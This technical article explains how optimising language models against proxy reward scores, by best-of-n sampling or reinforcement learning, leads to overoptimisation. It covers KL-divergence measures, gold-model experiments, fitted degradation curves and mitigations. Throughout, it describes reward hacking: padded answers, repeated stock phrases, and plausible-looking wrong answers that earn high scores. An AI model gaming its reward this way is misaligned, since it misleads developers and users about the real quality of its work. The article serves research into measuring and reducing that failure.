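# Selection-based and gradient-based overoptimisation of proxy scores

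## Proxy scores, true scores and two kinds of optimiser

A proxy score is a number that an optimiser can raise directly and that stands in for something harder to measure. Exam marks stand in for learning, and a machine learning model's test score stands in for how well it will serve its users. The substitution works while the two move together, but they tend to stop moving together when the proxy is optimised hard enough. Economists call this tendency Goodhart's law, after a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

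Researchers have measured the effect in the length of language models' answers. Developers commonly tune a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RLHF with WebGPT, a set of human-judged answers to open-ended questions, and the average answer grew from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. To see how much of the gain in score came from length, they compared scores within bins 20 tokens wide, and only 2% of the gain remained. On technical questions from Stack Exchange 53% remained, perhaps because the answers there were already close to the length limit.

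The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2023. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning against a length-biased score lengthened the average answer of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested the scoring models on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. One pair consists of a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise and a 41-word version that adds little. The scoring models chose the padded answer in 60.1% of such pairs. Across five such features, including length, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

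### The terms

A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. One response drawn from it and scored is a rollout. The scoring model in RLHF is a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number R(x, y). Its training assumes that the probability of people preferring response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))),

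so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of preference. Only differences between scores carry meaning, and the zero point is arbitrary.

In the length case, the reward model's output is the proxy score. The true score is the quality we actually want, which here is how good the answer is for the person who asked. Nobody can observe that directly, so experiments use a stand-in, such as a larger reward model or a held-out test. The proxy-true gap is the amount by which the proxy score overstates the true score at a given point in optimisation. Overoptimisation is the range in which the proxy score still rises while the true score stalls or falls.

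Proxy scores can come from AI judges and programmatic checkers such as unit tests, as well as from human comparisons (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). An AI judge's biases carry over into the proxy, and a programmatic checker that tests only the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer reached by guessing.

### What each optimiser changes

Selection-based optimisation generates candidates, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring ones, without computing gradients. Gradient-based optimisation changes a model's weights step by step in the direction estimated to raise the score.

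| Method | What goes in | What changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | A fixed policy, one prompt, a proxy score | Only the choice among n sampled responses | One response |
| Prompt search | A fixed model, starting instructions, a set of scored examples | The wording of the instructions | New instructions for all later inputs |
| Reinforcement learning | An initial policy, many prompts, a proxy score | The model's weights | A new policy |

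Best-of-n samples every candidate from the initial policy, so it can only return responses that this policy could produce. Prompt search often works in generations, with new candidates descending from earlier winners. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) counts this kind of evolutionary selection as a form of selection pressure in its own right. Reinforcement learning also builds on earlier results, but it does so by changing the weights. It samples rollouts, scores them, shifts the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely, and then samples again from the changed policy. Evolution strategies fall between the two kinds of optimiser. They change the weights, but they find the direction of the change by adding random noise to the weights, scoring the perturbed models and averaging the noise weighted by score.

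The choice of optimiser can matter even when the proxy is as simple as answer length. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each WebGPT question and kept the longest. These answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of simulated comparisons against the starting model, no improvement. They also ran reinforcement learning with length as the only reward. Those answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, close to the 58% achieved with the full learned reward model. The comparison is loose because the reinforcement learning run rewarded closeness to a target of 156 tokens, while the sampling run took the longest answer. The simulated judges may also favour longer answers. Still, the two optimisers produced different text when optimising roughly the same quantity. This raises the practical question of whether any single measure of optimisation strength can predict the gap between proxy and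 true scores for both kinds of optimiser.

### KL divergence and its square root

The most widely used measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimised policy's outputs have moved from the initial policy's. For an optimised policy π and an initial policy π₀, it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

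Suppose a policy answers a question either briefly or at length, with probability 0.5 each, and optimisation raises the probability of a long answer to 0.9. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Exchanging the two policies changes the result of the formula to 0.511. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and there are too many possible responses to list, so in reinforcement learning researchers estimate the average from sampled rollouts.

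The standard curves plot scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The same toy policy makes the reason visible:

| Probability of a long answer | Rise from 0.5 | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.142 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.287 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.607 |

Doubling the rise in the probability of a long answer, from 0.1 to 0.2, quadruples the KL divergence and doubles d. If a long answer scores 1 and a short one scores 0, the average proxy score rises by the same amount as that probability, so a plot of the score against d is nearly straight.

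*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) argues that, for small changes to the policy, reward should rise roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the new policy matches the initial one, so it grows with the square of a small change. The initial policy has not been tuned for the reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a peak, and reward grows in direct proportion to the change. The paper's training runs approximately follow this linear relationship between reward and d. Because the argument covers only small changes under one optimiser, it does not establish that a d of 2 represents the same optimisation pressure under best-of-n as under reinforcement learning.

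Many RLHF systems also use KL divergence to limit how far the policy moves. They train on R(x, y) minus a constant times the KL divergence, so each nat of divergence lowers the training objective by a fixed amount.

### Two sources of the gap

A proxy score can overstate the true score for two reasons. One is misspecification, where the proxy measures the wrong thing, and the resulting gap remains however much evaluation data goes into the score. For example, the reward model that favours long answers would still overrate them if they were scored on ten thousand more prompts.

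Finite-sample error is the part that comes from averaging the score over few examples. Suppose twenty candidate prompts for a classification task all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is scored on 50 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 82%. The winner is no better than the rest, and on fresh examples it will fall back to 70%. With 5,000 examples per prompt, the winner would score about 71%. Accuracy is a sound measure here, and more data fixes the problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law.

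The division between sampling error and misspecification is a little less clear for reward models. Some of a reward model's errors begin as sampling error, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons and picks up chance patterns in them. Those errors are fixed once training ends, and scoring more rollouts will not average them away, so for the optimiser they count as misspecification.

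An experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* exposes errors of this sort. The researchers split their comparisons into halves, trained a separate reward model on each, optimised policies against one model and scored the results with the other. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. This gap can reveal only mistakes that the two models do not share. If both halves of the data led the models to favour longer responses, both scores would rise together as responses grew longer.

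### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four types, of which two matter most here. (The others involve intervening on causes, and agents who game the measure.)

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. In the simplest model the proxy is the true score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, a candidate with proxy score s has an expected true score of

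s × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has one third the variance of the true score, the true score rises on average by three quarters of a point for each point of proxy score. The gap between the two scores keeps growing as the proxy score rises, but the average true score never falls, so picking the candidate with the highest proxy score remains the right choice. The twenty prompts are the limiting case, in which all candidates have the same true score and selection favours only noise.

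Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, so the true score can fall while the proxy score rises. For example, longer answers may well be better within the range of 50 to 150 tokens that a reward model saw in training, but extra length may not help at 500 tokens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and points out that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

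A falling true score proves extremal Goodhart only when the noise is well behaved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses the same additive model and shows that if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring candidates. The true score can then fall without a change of regime, because a few candidates with enormous errors displace the good ones.

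### The gold-model experiment

An experimenter has to measure the true score repeatedly during optimisation to see it fall. This is expensive with human judges, because the differences are small and each point on a curve needs many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a model, and researchers have built on their method since.

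Their "gold" reward model has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system. A policy generated two rollouts for each prompt, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring one always became the preferred answer. The researchers produced 100,000 comparisons this way, held back 10% for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores along the way. Because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, they shifted every scale so that the initial policy averages zero.

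One of their examples puts the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" to a policy under best-of-n, using a proxy with 12 million parameters. The best of 10 samples is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the selected answer is a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it is an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score can vary erratically like this on a single question, but its average over many prompts rises and then falls, along a different fitted curve for each optimiser.

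The design allows precise measurement but has limits. The gold and proxy models share the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real settings. A more serious limit, which they also state, is that the set-up captures the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but not any mismatch between those labels and what people actually want. As an example of the second mismatch, they cite an earlier robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball.

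Length bias can enter at this point too. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), an analysis of answers to clinical cases, found that preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to have worse ratings on the measures that matter for safety. A gold model trained on such judgements would reward longer, less safe answers, and a proxy that matched it perfectly would show no gap between proxy and gold scores.

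## How best-of-n sampling degrades as candidates are added

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n independent responses to a prompt, and nothing carries over to the next prompt. For a given policy and reward model, how strongly the method optimises the proxy depends only on n. At n = 1, the output is an ordinary sample from the initial policy.

An experimenter can trace the whole curve from a single pool of responses per prompt. Suppose the pool holds N responses in order of proxy score. The response ranked k from the bottom is the best of a random subset of n with probability

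C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a pool of four with n = 2, the top response wins half of the subsets, the next one a third and the one below that a sixth. Weighting the true scores by these probabilities gives the expected true score at n. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this sort for every n below their maximum, because it is less noisy than drawing fresh subsets again and again.

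### The KL divergence of the winner

The distance that best-of-n moves from the initial policy can be calculated from the ranks of the scores alone. A response's percentile u is the probability that a fresh sample from the initial policy would score lower. The highest-scoring of n samples falls below percentile u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹. A single sample's percentile is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so selection multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by nuⁿ⁻¹. With n = 10, the highest-scoring responses become ten times as likely, and a median response becomes about one-fiftieth as likely.

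The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over winners:

KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ [ln n + (n − 1) ln u] du = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n under the winner's density. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, reaches the same integral by way of exponential random variables. The formula gives 1.4 nats at n = 10, 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at n = 60,000. Beyond the first few candidates, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

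This formula for KL divergence depends only on n, not on the quality of the reward model. A perfect reward model and one that scored answers by an arbitrary hash of their text would produce the same divergence at the same n, although selecting by the hash would not improve the true score. So even within best-of-n, predicting the gap between proxy and true scores from KL divergence also requires some information about the reward model's errors.

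### Where the formula is only an upper bound

For years researchers treated the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the base policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one of which the reward model prefers. With ten samples, the preferred output is selected unless all ten are the other output, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 1,023/1,024. The true divergence is then 0.685 nats, and it can never exceed ln 2, or 0.693, which is its value when the policy always returns the preferred output. The formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

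The derivation fails here because it assumes that samples spread evenly over the percentiles. When half of all samples are the same top response, most extra candidates are duplicates. The formula is accurate when n times the winning response's probability under the initial policy is well below 1, because duplicates are then rare. If this product is well above 1, the error grows without limit as n rises.

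Long free-form answers usually pass this test because any particular page of text has a tiny probability, but short factual answers may not. When Beirami and colleagues ran the Gemma 9B model on the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 samples. The true divergence can also rise in steps. In another of their examples, the policy has five possible outputs, and the best has a probability of one in ten thousand. The divergence levels off early, then rises again when n approaches 10,000 and the best output starts to appear among the samples. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the selected output's probability under the initial policy, and it follows the true value closely in their numerical tests.

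Mroueh extended the upper bound to reward models that give several responses the same score, and showed that the bound is exact when scores are continuous and have no ties. Where the bound is not exact, a degradation curve plotted with it places best-of-n too far to the right and understates how much score it gains per nat.

### When the true score keeps rising

If the true score and the independent error in the regressional Goodhart model are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, then on average half of the winner's proxy score is true score and half is error.

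| n | d | Expected proxy score | Expected true score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

The gap and the true score both grow about two and a half times between 10 and 10,000 candidates.

Both scores lie close to a straight line in d, the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh explains why. Suppose the scores of the initial policy's responses have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Then no policy at a given KL divergence can raise the average score by more than

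σ × √(2 × KL).

At n = 10,000 this ceiling is 5.73, and best-of-n reaches 5.45, about 95% of it. The ceiling applies to every optimiser, including reinforcement learning, and could be higher only if the initial policy's scores had heavier tails.

Gao and colleagues prove that the Gaussian result also holds approximately when the error is not Gaussian, provided that the error is small and bounded and the true score is normally distributed. Such error cannot explain the fall in the gold score in their experiments.

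### Rare errors and bad outliers

Suppose instead that the proxy matches the true score on 999 of every 1,000 responses and overrates the remaining one by ten points. The true score is still normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The effect of adding candidates depends on whether the overrated responses have ordinary or low true scores. The last column below shows the case where every overrated response has a true score of −2.

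| n | Chance that the candidates include an overrated response | True score of the winner, if overrated responses are ordinary | True score of the winner, if overrated responses are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.50 | −2.00 |

At small n the flaw hardly matters, because the candidates seldom include an overrated response. By n = 1,000 they usually do, and its ten extra points place it above every accurately scored response. If the overrated responses are of ordinary quality, the selected response's true score drops and then starts to recover, because at n = 10,000 the candidates include about ten overrated responses and the best of them is selected. If the overrated responses are bad, the selected response is far worse than a random sample.

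*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses errors with a power-law tail. With such an error the recovery does not occur, because each increase in n brings in still larger errors. If the density of the error falls as 1/z³, a candidate with a large proxy score s has an expected true score of about 3/s, so a winner with a proxy score of 30 has an average true score of only about 0.1. As n grows, the winner's average true score falls back towards the average of the initial policy. It does not fall below that average, because an independent error carries no information about quality. It can do so only if the proxy overrates responses that are worse than average.

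Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to extremal Goodhart, as selection moves towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. They use regressional Goodhart to explain why the gold score initially rises more slowly than the proxy score. The experiments do not separate the two mechanisms directly. A heavy-tailed error would also bend the gold score curve downwards.

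### The fitted curve

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the average gold score with

R(d) = d(a − b × d),

where a and b are positive constants for a given reward model. The first term is a straight line in d, like the Gaussian case, and the second takes away an amount proportional to the KL divergence. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b), and returns to zero at d = a/b. Zero is the score of the initial policy. The return to zero comes at twice the peak's d and therefore at four times its KL divergence.

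If the peak is at 4 nats, which takes about 147 candidates, the zero comes at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million. The decline in between is slow:

| n | KL (nats) | Share of the peak gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 83% |
| 147 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 81% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0% |

On this curve, ten candidates give a slightly better true score than ten thousand, using a thousandth of the computation. Sampling moderately past the peak wastes computation but lowers quality only a little.

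Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because they fixed the shape of the curve before seeing the new data. But the test covered only one family of models and one gold reward model. They report visually similar results on WebGPT but did not repeat the prediction test there.

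Both constants change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count, and b shrinks as the model grows. Gao and colleagues interpret the shrinking b as a steady gain in robustness. More comparison data also helps, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

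Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same size. A given KL divergence therefore indicated a similar degree of overoptimisation in both policies, as long as the reward model and method stayed the same.

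The formula describes the gold score, but the gap between the proxy and gold scores also depends on the proxy score, for which Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula. Plotted against d, the proxy scores look nearly straight, but they bend slightly, and a straight line fits them poorly. A developer who knows a and b can predict where the gold score will peak, but needs a separate measurement to know how far the proxy score will exceed it.

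The fitted curve cannot hold indefinitely. Mroueh's ceiling limits losses as well as gains, so a true score with Gaussian-like tails under the initial policy can fall no faster than in proportion to d, whereas the curve eventually falls in proportion to d². The curve breaks this limit only somewhere beyond the point where it crosses zero, which in the example above is past 24 million candidates.

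### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

According to later theory, the accuracy a reward model needs for best-of-n to stay safe as n grows depends on whether that accuracy holds for every response or only on average.

If the proxy's error is at most ε on every response, the winner's true score is at most 2ε below the highest true score among the candidates. This is because the winner's proxy score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, and each of those two proxy scores is off by at most ε. Adding candidates cannot lower the highest true score among them, so no increase in n can lower the expected true score of the winner by more than 2ε. Mroueh proves a guarantee of this type and connects it with the finding that best-of-n degrades less as the reward model approaches the gold model.

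Nobody can check every possible response, though. Developers test reward models on samples, and a good result on samples shows only that the error is small on average. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse best-of-n under this weaker kind of accuracy. They measure regret, the shortfall in expected true score against the best policy available for comparison. One of their proofs constructs a case in which the regret of best-of-n is at least

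(1 − e⁻³) × √(n × ε² / 32), or about 0.17 × ε × √n,

where ε² is now the average squared error of the reward model. Quadrupling the number of candidates doubles this lower bound.

The construction in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses a response whose probability under the initial policy is at least 3/n, so the chance that it appears among n candidates is more than 95%. The response can still be rare enough that a large error on it adds little to the average squared error. With n = 100, its probability can be 3%, and an error of 0.58 on it adds only 0.01 to the average. With more candidates, the response can be rarer, so a larger error on it can add the same amount.

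Selection multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of the square of this factor is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the winner's average error is therefore at most about ε√(n/2). This upper bound and the lower bound both grow with the square root of n, so the worst-case error does too.

Subtracting 1 from the average squared factor gives the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two policies. For best-of-n at n = 1,000, it is about 499, while the KL divergence is 5.9. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so it increases only slightly as a larger n makes rare errors more harmful. However, the worst case can be far from the typical one. In the Gaussian example, where ε is 1, the calculation would permit an average error of 7.1 at n = 100, but the actual average is 1.77.

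The constructed case also changes with n. It shows that average accuracy alone cannot rule out a decline, but it does not predict the curve of any particular reward model. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) have since used different assumptions to reconsider whether best-of-n is suboptimal.

### Soft best-of-n

If rare, overrated responses cause the decline, a method that does not always take the top score should suffer less. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates as before and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to

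exp(β × proxy score).

At β = 0, every candidate has the same chance of being selected, and the method reproduces the initial policy. As β grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With three candidates scoring 1, 2 and 3 and β = 1, their chances are 9%, 24% and 67%.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found in theory and in experiments that this smoothing reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor. Their measure of the reward model's error is the average squared error at β = 0. As β rises, the measure gives more weight to the largest errors, until only the largest counts, so sharper selection requires the reward model to be accurate on rarer responses.

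In smoothed best-of-n sampling with β fixed, adding candidates brings the policy closer to a limit, so past a certain n, extra candidates add almost no optimisation pressure. In the limiting policy, each response's initial probability is multiplied by exp(β × proxy score) and rescaled. This is also the ideal solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

In the earlier example of bad, overrated responses, the result of soft best-of-n depends heavily on β. With unlimited candidates, its true score ends at about 0.4 for β = 0.5 and about −0.9 for β = 1, compared with −2 for ordinary best-of-n. An overrated response has a proxy score of 8, so at β = 1 its weight is e⁸, or about 3,000, which more than offsets its frequency of one in a thousand. At β = 0.5 the weight is only about 55.

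Protection against overoptimisation can lower the true score when the reward model is sound. In the Gaussian case with β = 0.5, the expected true score cannot exceed 0.5 with any number of candidates, whereas ordinary best-of-n reaches 1.09 with ten. The right β depends on errors that the developer has not seen. According to Aminian and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) address the same problem with a variant called Best-of-Poisson and a hedging framework.

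### Pessimistic selection

Another remedy lowers the scores of responses that the reward model is likely to score incorrectly. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which keeps the selected responses close to the initial policy, as measured by chi-squared divergence. They prove that its performance is optimal in their setting and does not degrade as n increases. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that the algorithm is too conservative in practice because it penalises unusual responses even when the reward model scores them correctly.

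A method called caution penalises each response individually. It trains a small network on ordinary responses from the policy to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts well on text like its training data but badly on unfamiliar text. The method subtracts a multiple of the network's squared prediction error from each response's proxy score, then selects the response with the highest result.

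Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and scored them with an open reward model called OASST. The true score was whether the final answer was correct. They tested on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the accuracy at the best n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

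| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on the three benchmarks fell by about 8, 3 and 16 percentage points. The KL formula gives 5.2 nats at n = 512 for all three, and the policy and reward model were also the same. Only the questions differed, and that difference was enough to change the loss from modest to near-total.

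The BigBench-Hard figures also suggest that independent error alone doesn't explain the decline, because such error, however large, could only bring accuracy back to that of a single random sample. Yu and colleagues argue that on unfamiliar, difficult questions the reward model systematically gives higher scores to answers that look thorough but are wrong. Choosing the most familiar-looking response without using the reward model worked better on both of the harder benchmarks, which is consistent with that explanation.

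The penalty works better with features that the reward model uses. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, a strong penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 from 71.2% to 81.0%. A penalty of the same strength gave 74.9% when it used a random network's features instead of the reward model's. Using a predictor that fitted the features more closely did not help, apparently because it also became good at predicting unfamiliar text.

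Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with n under the penalty, but their averages fall 1.5 points from the peak. In the pair of answers they examine in detail, the rejected one is long, wrong and not in the required format, while the chosen one is short, correct and properly formatted. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a preference for the expected format, which would help less on tasks where good answers have no standard form.

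## How reinforcement learning degrades as the policy moves

Reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, so late in training it can end up scoring responses that the initial policy would almost never have produced.

### One update, repeated

In a policy-gradient update, the policy answers a prompt several times and the reward model scores each answer. The weights then move in the direction

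average of (R(x, y) − average score for the prompt) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of response y fastest. The difference in brackets is the response's advantage. A response with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this form. It is a simplified version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm in recent experiments.

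Suppose a reward model overrates a stock phrase and gives one point each time it appears. The policy writes ten-sentence answers, and each sentence has a 10% chance of containing the phrase. Four rollouts contain it 0, 1, 1 and 2 times. Their average score is 1, so their advantages are −1, 0, 0 and +1. The update makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely. Because the same weights produce every sentence, the phrase becomes a little more common everywhere. The next batch has a higher average, so an answer needs more repetitions to score above average.

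The initial policy has a one in ten billion chance of writing an answer with the phrase in all ten sentences. The best of 1,000 samples from that policy will usually contain the phrase five times. Once repeated updates have raised the chance per sentence to 80%, about one answer in nine contains it ten times. Training can reach this point even if no early batch includes such an answer, as long as some answers in those batches repeat the phrase slightly more often than others.

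The changed policy has a KL divergence of 13.6 nats from the initial one. Best-of-n would need about 2.2 million candidates per prompt to move that far, and the selected responses would contain the phrase seven or eight times, close to the changed policy's average of eight. In this simple case, the two optimisers do similar damage at the same KL divergence, but reinforcement learning gets there with far less computation.

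Early updates tend to push the policy in similar directions, so the distance it moves should grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and the KL divergence with the square of that number. Gao and colleagues observed roughly quadratic growth in runs without a KL penalty. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the KL divergence, whereas doubling n in best-of-n adds at most 0.7 nats. Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which slows this growth by discouraging large moves away from a recent version of the policy. Their larger policy moved less than the smaller one in the same number of steps, so the same number of steps does not apply the same optimisation pressure to both.

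### The fitted curve

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the average gold score with

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are again positive constants, with different values from those for best-of-n. The slope of the curve is a − b log d − b. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

where the gold score is b times d. The curve returns to zero when log d = a/b. That is e times the peak's d, and therefore e², or about 7.4, times its KL divergence. For best-of-n the corresponding figure is four times.

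If d grows in proportion to the number of steps, the formula also describes the course of a training run:

| Training steps, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | −155% |

A run whose true score peaks at step 1,000 would lose its entire gain by about step 2,700. In the earlier best-of-n example, the number of candidates had to rise from 147 to 24 million before the entire gain was lost. It is therefore much easier to train for too long than to sample too many candidates.

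Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for reward models of different sizes, while b shrank as the reward model grew. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, small changes in b move it a long way. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the peak is at 20 nats. Cutting b by a tenth moves it to 35 nats and raises its height by 19%. With the best-of-n formula, the same cut would move a peak at 20 nats only to about 25.

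The formula fails near d = 0, where its slope grows without limit. If the true score has Gaussian-like tails, such a slope is impossible, because Mroueh's ceiling limits the gain to a fixed multiple of d. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but the other formulas they tried fitted and extrapolated worse. As with best-of-n, they had no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, and their fits underestimated it at high KL divergence.

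They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of refreshing the reward model with new human comparisons during training. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score is

d(a − b log d + b log k).

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. This prediction is too optimistic to take literally, because many short stages rely on the steep part of the curve near zero, where the formula is least reliable. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down below some minimum distance, and they did not test the prediction.

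### What a KL penalty changes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how implementations spread a KL penalty with coefficient λ over the tokens of a response. Each token costs approximately

λ × (log π(token) − log π₀(token)),

while the reward model's score usually comes only at the end. A token whose probability has risen from 10% to 50% costs 1.6λ.

Soft best-of-n with β = 1/λ approaches the ideal policy under this penalty as the number of candidates grows without limit. If the proxy overrates a response by one point, that error alone multiplies the response's weight by 7 at λ = 0.5, by 55 at λ = 0.25 and by 22,000 at λ = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, for optimally trained policies, the effect of an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

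A stronger KL penalty limits the damage much as stopping training sooner does. Gao and colleagues compared runs with different penalties and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence reached. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, at a score and KL divergence that an unpenalised run would also have passed through.

At a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one but the same gold scores, so the gap between their proxy and gold scores was larger. Even with the same reward model and algorithm, KL divergence predicted the gold score but not the gap. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

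Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found little benefit from the KL penalty in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They repeated the gold-model design with gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then trained policies against those judges with GRPO. Adding the penalty did not improve the policies, so they left it out by default.

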